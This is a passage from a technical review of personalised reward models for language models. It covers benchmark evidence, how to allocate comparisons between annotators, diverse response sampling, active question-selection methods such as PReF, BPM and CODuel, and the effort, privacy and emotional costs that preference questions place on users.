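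Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, scoring 72% to 76% in the three subject areas with no information about the user. A general Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 67% to 72%. GPO and VPL scored 58% to 68%, and PAL was at about chance. Ma and colleagues also trained a shared reward model for comparison. GPO and VPL beat it by 6 to 10 points in two of the three areas, but it scored only 58% to 61%.

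These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can tell users apart. Each pair is labelled for only one user, so no pair comes with a second user who prefers the other response. A model can therefore do well by recognising which response covers the points that most people asking the question would want. Ma and colleagues attribute the good scores of models given no user information to an overlap between personal rubrics and common preferences. The benchmark is also a poor fit for methods that learn from a history of choices, because it has only one question per user, and the researchers had to adapt the personalised models to it. Annotators judged the responses against the rubrics, so the labels don't record the choices of the people who asked the questions.

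### Why might the personal terms add so little?

A shortage of disputed pairs is a plausible explanation for the results on PRISM, where most comparisons are between two responses from the same model. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where the prompting was designed to produce diverse responses.

Having few answers from each person could also explain the result on PRISM and the losses for new users who gave only five or ten answers. It doesn't easily explain the null result for known users in Community Alignment, where a typical user supplied about 135 training answers (60% of a median of 225 comparisons).

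A rough calculation suggests that personalisation might add only about two percentage points of accuracy. Suppose the average user's reward gap is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's difference from that gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person then disagrees with the average user on about 15% of pairs. A perfect shared model would be right about 67% of the time, the same accuracy as RBD's population direction, and a perfect personalised model about 69%. The gain is small because people mostly disagree with the average user on close calls, where their own choices are also inconsistent.

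If those differences were spread evenly over eight features, 135 answers would be enough to estimate nearly half of the personal variation, for a gain of about 1 point. RBD's results varied by only about 0.2 points, so a gain of that size should have shown up if RBD had learned the right features. The null result is evidence against stable differences this large, at least along directions the model could learn from 200 people.

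However, RBD may have lacked the right features, because it used a frozen reward model trained on shared preferences, which may not represent the qualities people disagree about. This is probably why retraining only the final layer failed in Barreto and colleagues' tests. Eldagla and colleagues' controls can't rule this out, because the planted preferences were directions in the frozen model's feature space, which guaranteed that the features could express them.

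P-RLHF and VRF adjusted the language model itself during training, and both predicted people's choices a few points better. The gain may come from features that better capture personal tastes, but adjusting the model also helps it learn shared preferences. Training RBD's features along with its user vectors, and then removing the personal terms, would show which effect is larger.

People may also differ in ways that a single vector can't describe. For example, someone might want cautious medical advice but blunt feedback on an essay. RBD uses one set of weights per user for every prompt, so opposite preferences on different topics could cancel out. The survey behind Community Alignment found that preferences vary widely within every country, so it seems unlikely that everyone wants the same thing. It is more plausible that each person's stable tastes have only a small effect on most of their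 choices, compared with response quality, the topic and chance.

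## How should new comparisons be chosen?

A developer collecting new comparisons can choose whom to ask, which responses to offer and which pair each person sees next, and so can avoid pairs that reveal little about individuals.

### Many people or many answers each?

Suppose a developer tests one reward model on m people, who each answer n comparisons. The model's average loss on those answers, L_S, is an estimate of L_D, its average loss over the whole population. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

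|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gmv)], with g = ln(2/δ) and v = W/n + B.

W measures how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people, as in the bound discussed earlier. The proof treats each person's average loss as a single observation with variance v, then applies Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded, independent quantities.

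Asking each person more questions shrinks W/n but leaves B unchanged. With a fixed budget of k = mn answers and many people, the bound is close to √(2gv/m), and

v/m = (W + nB) / k.

The contribution of W depends only on the budget, while the contribution of B grows with the number of answers per person, n, so the bound is lowest when n = 1. The table shows the bound for a budget of 10,000 answers, with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

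| Answers per person | People | Largest likely error in the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |

However, the bound applies to a model that already has a vector for each user, and one answer can't determine a vector. Barreto and colleagues deal with this by building the estimation into the model, which first fits each user's weights to a few of their answers and then predicts another answer. Each user must therefore supply answers for both steps.

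This changes the best allocation. If fitting takes 10 answers per person and the model must predict a separate set, the developer should minimise (W/n + B)(10 + n), where n now counts only the predicted answers. With the same W and B, the minimum is at about n = 6, for a total of 16 answers per person. If fitting takes 30 answers, the best total is about 41.

A developer may also be unable to learn what users share if each user answers too few comparisons. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies the ideal-point model, in which people prefer responses closer to their own ideal. Responses are points in a space with d dimensions, and all users measure distance with the same unknown metric, which sets how much each quality counts. The paper proves that if the responses have no special structure and each user answers d or fewer comparisons,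 the answers are compatible with every possible metric. This holds even if infinitely many users report exactly how strong their preferences are.

With two qualities, such as formality and length, a user's ideal point has two unknown coordinates. If the user answers only two comparisons, some ideal point will fit both answers whatever metric we assume. Adding another user who answers two comparisons doesn't help, because that user's ideal point adds two more unknowns. Only a user's third answer can contradict the assumed metric.

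The same counting argument applies to a weighted sum of learned features. If each user has six weights and answers six comparisons, almost any six features can fit the data unless a penalty or prior makes some weights more plausible than others.

Once each person answers enough questions, adding people becomes very useful. *One for All* (Canal and colleagues, 2022) shows that sharing the metric across users reduces the comparisons needed per user from the order of d² to the order of d, which is roughly what estimating the ideal point alone requires. Wang and colleagues find an exception to their negative result when responses fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Each person can then answer a few questions about one group, and the developer can combine what different people reveal about different groups.

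The Community Alignment dataset is a compromise between recruiting many people and collecting many answers from each. Its 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, versus 19 in PRISM. Recruiting more people also adds work, because each new annotator needs training and checks before their answers are useful.

A developer can also choose annotators by how reliable they seem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews methods that give annotator j a "rationality" parameter β_j, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model. When someone is nearly undecided, doubling β_j makes their answer about four times as informative. But if the model assumes one reward function for everyone, a person whose tastes are consistent but opposite to that function will seem to choose at random. Selecting annotators this way could exclude the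 people a personalised model needs to learn about.

### Offering responses that differ

Even well-chosen people can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people's preferences varied widely, while 21 language models mostly gave secular, self-expressive responses. Each survey participant saw 20 prompts, each with four responses: two that expressed opposing values, one balanced response and a language model's default answer.

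The researchers scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 on two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression, and used GPT-4o to score the models' responses the same way. In English, only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. Making the models choose words more randomly did not consistently widen the range of values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed this with "negatively correlated sampling", in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They implemented it simply by prompting one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The prompt doesn't mention the two scales.

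| Share of sets with at least one response that is | Four separate samples | One prompt for four diverse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival-oriented | 30% | 53% |

The difference adds up over a questionnaire. If each set independently has a 15% chance of including a traditional response, a person who sees ten sets has a 20% chance of never seeing one. If the chance per set is 60%, the chance of never seeing one falls to about 0.01%.

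The researchers built three versions of PRISM with the same prompts to test whether more varied responses make preferences easier to learn. One used separate samples from a single Llama model, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used diverse responses from the same Llama model. An automated judge labelled the responses according to one value at a time, such as traditional over secular. The researchers then trained models on each version and used the same judge to assess whether the trained models' responses expressed that value better than the original model's.

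Fine-tuned models won close to half of the comparisons with the first two versions and about 70% to 90% with the diverse responses. So one model with a better prompt produced more useful data than 21 models sampled separately. However, each trained model had to learn only one value, from labels that all favoured it. The test shows that the responses contained the necessary contrasts, but not that a model could work out which person holds which values.

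For Community Alignment, annotators picked the best of four responses at each turn. On the first turn, three came from the diversity prompt and the fourth was a default Llama response. Annotators judged responses to set prompts, which make it possible to compare one person's choices with another's, and to prompts they wrote themselves. They also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons, which can help a developer tell whether people disagreed because they have different values or because they read the question differently. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English.

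Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from individual reward functions on this dataset, so more varied responses are not enough for personalisation. One possible reason is that the prompt varies the values expressed in the responses, while many everyday disagreements are about length and format. A developer interested in those disagreements could ask for responses that vary in style but not content.

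### One round of choosing a pair

The developer can then score each candidate pair by how much information it is expected to give about the user, using the mutual-information measure introduced earlier.

Suppose every user puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and a weight of either 1 or −1 on each of formality and caveats. After some earlier answers from a new user, the model assigns a 90% probability to the user liking formality and a 50% probability to them liking caveats. There are four candidate pairs for the next comparison.

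| How the first response differs from the second | Information now | Information after the user rejects extra caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Two units more accurate | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two units more formal | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Two more caveats | 0.47 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Two units more formal, with two fewer caveats | 0.32 bits | 0.24 bits |

One round then works as follows:

1. **Score the pairs.** For each pair, the model calculates how likely each type of user is to choose the first response. The accuracy pair scores zero because every type would choose the same way.
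2. **Ask.** The caveats pair has the highest score, so the user sees that one and picks the response with fewer caveats.
3. **Update.** A user who dislikes caveats makes that choice 88% of the time, and one who likes them 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user dislikes caveats rises from 50% to 88%.
4. **Score again.** A second question about caveats would now reveal less. The best pair varies both qualities at once. The model expects the user to choose the formal response with fewer caveats, and a different choice would cast doubt on both of its beliefs.

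Poddar and colleagues use the same measure in variational preference learning (VPL), but choose a whole set of questions at once. They sample candidate sets from the dataset and keep the one whose answers should reveal the most about the user vector. In simulated control tasks, where an agent or robot had to infer what a user wanted, this method needed half as many questions to perform as well as random selection. They suggest using it with language models but did not test it there.

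The calculation assumes that all possible answers are equally likely. This makes it easy to compute, but it could overrate a pair whose answer is predictable, where only a very unlikely choice would reveal much. Choosing the whole set in advance also means later questions can't depend on earlier answers.

### Asking about the least certain direction

The rule in PReF, the weighted-sum model from Shenfeld and colleagues, doesn't need a list of user types. It looks for the pair whose reward gap could be furthest from the current estimate, given the weights that are still plausible for this user. They show that this amounts to maximising

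√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ),

where Δ is the difference in features between the two responses. H is the sum of the Fisher information matrices from the user's past answers, plus β on the diagonal for regularisation.

Suppose a user has answered four questions that each varied formality by one unit, and was nearly undecided each time. Each answer adds 0.25 to the formality entry of H. With β = 0.1, that entry is now 1.1, while the entry for caveats is still 0.1. A one-unit difference in formality then scores 0.95 and a one-unit difference in caveats scores 3.2, so the next question should be about caveats. If the user is nearly undecided on that question too, the score for caveats falls to 1.7.

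PReF can also create a new pair of responses to compare. It finds the direction in which its estimate of the user's weights is least certain, then steers a language model to write one response on each side of the midpoint along that direction. In simulations, 15 questions chosen by PReF worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The rule has two weaknesses compared with information gain. It starts with equal uncertainty in every direction, so it may choose comparisons that test a quality everyone values equally. A developer could fix this by starting from the covariance of known users' weights. The rule also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which lowers a pair's score when the answer is easy to predict.

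### Knowing when the answers have settled little

Choosing the next question requires a good estimate of what remains uncertain. *The Missing Coefficients*, by Shen and colleagues, proposes Bayesian pairwise merging (BPM), which provides such an estimate from a fixed set of answers but doesn't select questions.

BPM starts with a library of language models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. A user's personal model is a weighted average of these models' parameters, with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1. The prior treats all the measures alike, so the weights start out equal. Each comparison then updates the distribution over weights through the Bradley–Terry model, and BPM uses the mean of the updated distribution as the weights. BPM summarises the remaining uncertainty by dividing the average standard deviation of the weights after the answers by the average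 before them. A ratio near 1 means the answers have barely reduced the uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues tested BPM on simulated users with libraries of 16 to 29 models. After 100 comparisons per user, a language model simulating the user chose BPM's output over the uniform average's in 92% of decided cases for medical summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. Gains appeared with as few as 10 comparisons. The simulated users were more consistent than people, because the researchers kept only choices that stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

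Although BPM estimates uncertainty carefully, the simulated users in all three tasks preferred models whose weights were fitted by maximum likelihood, with no prior. For medical summaries, BPM won only 28% of decided comparisons against these models. The maximum-likelihood weights varied more from one sample of 100 answers to another. BPM's more cautious weights stay closer to the uniform average, which may make the personal model too bland.

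In simulations that matched BPM's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. But intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and as reliable. So 10 or 25 answers did little to narrow the uncertainty about so many weights, though they could already improve the output. A developer could use BPM's distribution to score candidate pairs and stop asking once further answers would change little.

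### Learning while the user gets on with a task

Separate questionnaires take time, so a developer may prefer to learn from the choices people make while using a chatbot. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor that shows two answers to each question. The tutor can use six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. It starts with no preference data. Students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each and leave.

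Both answers count towards the cost. If U* is the value of the best available answer to this student, and U₁ and U₂ are the values of the two on display, the regret is

2U* − U₁ − U₂.

If the three best answers are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, showing the best two gives a regret of 0.1, and showing the second and third gives a regret of 0.7. Some regret is unavoidable because the tutor must show two different styles. Puech and colleagues subtract the minimum possible regret to get the excess regret.

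The CODuel method learns a distribution of preferences from completed sessions and uses it as the starting point for each new student. For every possible pair, it adds the expected regret now to the expected regret over the rest of the session, after updating the distribution on the student's choice. Suppose an informative pair adds 0.1 more regret now than the safest pair but would reduce regret by 0.01 on each later question. It is worth showing with 20 questions left, but not with five. On the last question, CODuel shows the two answers it predicts the student will like most.

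The table shows what share of the excess regret from random pairs each approach removed, for three groups of 350 simulated students. None of the students or topics were used to design the method.

| Approach | Eight new student profiles | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits plus personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair of styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
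| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear rule for each student, found afterwards | 85% | 81% | 82% |

For the first group, excess regret per question was 0.28 with random pairs and 0.14 with CODuel. In the first quarter of arrivals, it was 14% to 16% lower than when the tutor learned each student from scratch, and by the last quarter it was 27% to 31% lower.

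Most of this gain came from knowing the population, and hardly any from asking informative questions. On the students used for development, looking ahead reduced excess regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two answers that seemed best, which was not a statistically significant difference. Comparing those two answers may already be informative, since the tutor is often unsure which one the student prefers.

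Using other students' preferences can also give worse results than learning from scratch. CODuel therefore uses its population model only while that model better predicts the choices of students who have finished. In a simulated population with no shared structure, removing this check raised excess regret to 13% above that of learning from scratch.

A language model simulated the students, and its choices also determined the values used to calculate regret. In the study by Puech and colleagues, two authors judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The language model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two agreed with each other 70% of the time. This is evidence that the model interpreted the profiles much as a person would, but real students may not behave like their profiles.

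### When the model asks the wrong questions

All these selection rules rely on the current model's uncertainty estimates. If a user cares about humour and the model has no feature for it, no pair will score highly for differing in humour, and the chosen comparisons may never reveal that the user cares about it.

In simulated control tasks, deliberately choosing which pairs to ask about can give worse results than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method that picked pairs on which plausible reward functions disagreed. The method matched or beat the alternatives on most of the 12 tasks, but it did so badly on two that its average across all 12 was worse than that of random selection. The experiments simulated one annotator at a time, so they don't show how often this would happen with many different users.

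Including some random pairs can reveal preferences the model has missed. The developer also needs random pairs for testing, because results on selected pairs, like those on filtered datasets, can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

A model may also be uncertain about a comparison whose answer follows from the user's earlier choices. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, try to avoid asking about such comparisons. Automated checkers score each response on several qualities, so every past choice shows a trade-off the user accepts. Suppose a user has accepted one unit less clarity for three units more accuracy, and has also preferred the clearer of two equally accurate responses. The user should then accept half a unit less clarity for three units more accuracy, so the model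 needn't ask. These choices don't settle whether the user would give up one unit of clarity for one unit of accuracy.

The method discards responses that past choices rule out and, from the rest, picks the pair on which the remaining plausible trade-offs conflict most. Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share of questions wasted on ruled-out responses shrinks towards zero. But people are inconsistent, and one careless choice can make the method accept a trade-off the user dislikes. The method ignores a new choice only if it clearly contradicts everything inferred so far, so an early mistake may go uncorrected and rule out good responses.

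### What the questions cost the user

Wang and colleagues mention mental effort and privacy as reasons to ask each person only a few questions. Mental effort can also make answers less reliable. In the earlier example of two opposed types who pick their preferred response 90% of the time, one answer carried 0.53 bits. If tiredness lowers that rate to 75%, an answer carries only 0.19 bits, so the developer has to ask more questions of someone who is already tired. People in Bıyık and colleagues' robot experiments found well-chosen questions easier to answer, but they were choosing between two movements, which is much less work than reading two long responses.

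Choosing questions by information gain conflicts more directly with privacy, because it favors questions that reveal what distinguishes one person from another. A choice between a religious and a secular answer may score very highly for that reason, and may also expose something the user never meant to tell a company. A developer could exclude pairs on sensitive topics or subtract a penalty from their scores. Even questions about style would reveal something about a user's religious or political views if the two are correlated in the population.

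An informative pair may also be unpleasant to read. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. The user's choice between the two would reveal a lot about them, but one of the answers is likely to be unwelcome when they are already struggling. CODuel's regret would include this harm only if the estimated value of the unwelcome answer reflected how much it hurt. It would be kinder to learn the same preference from a less painful question, or to let the user state it directly.
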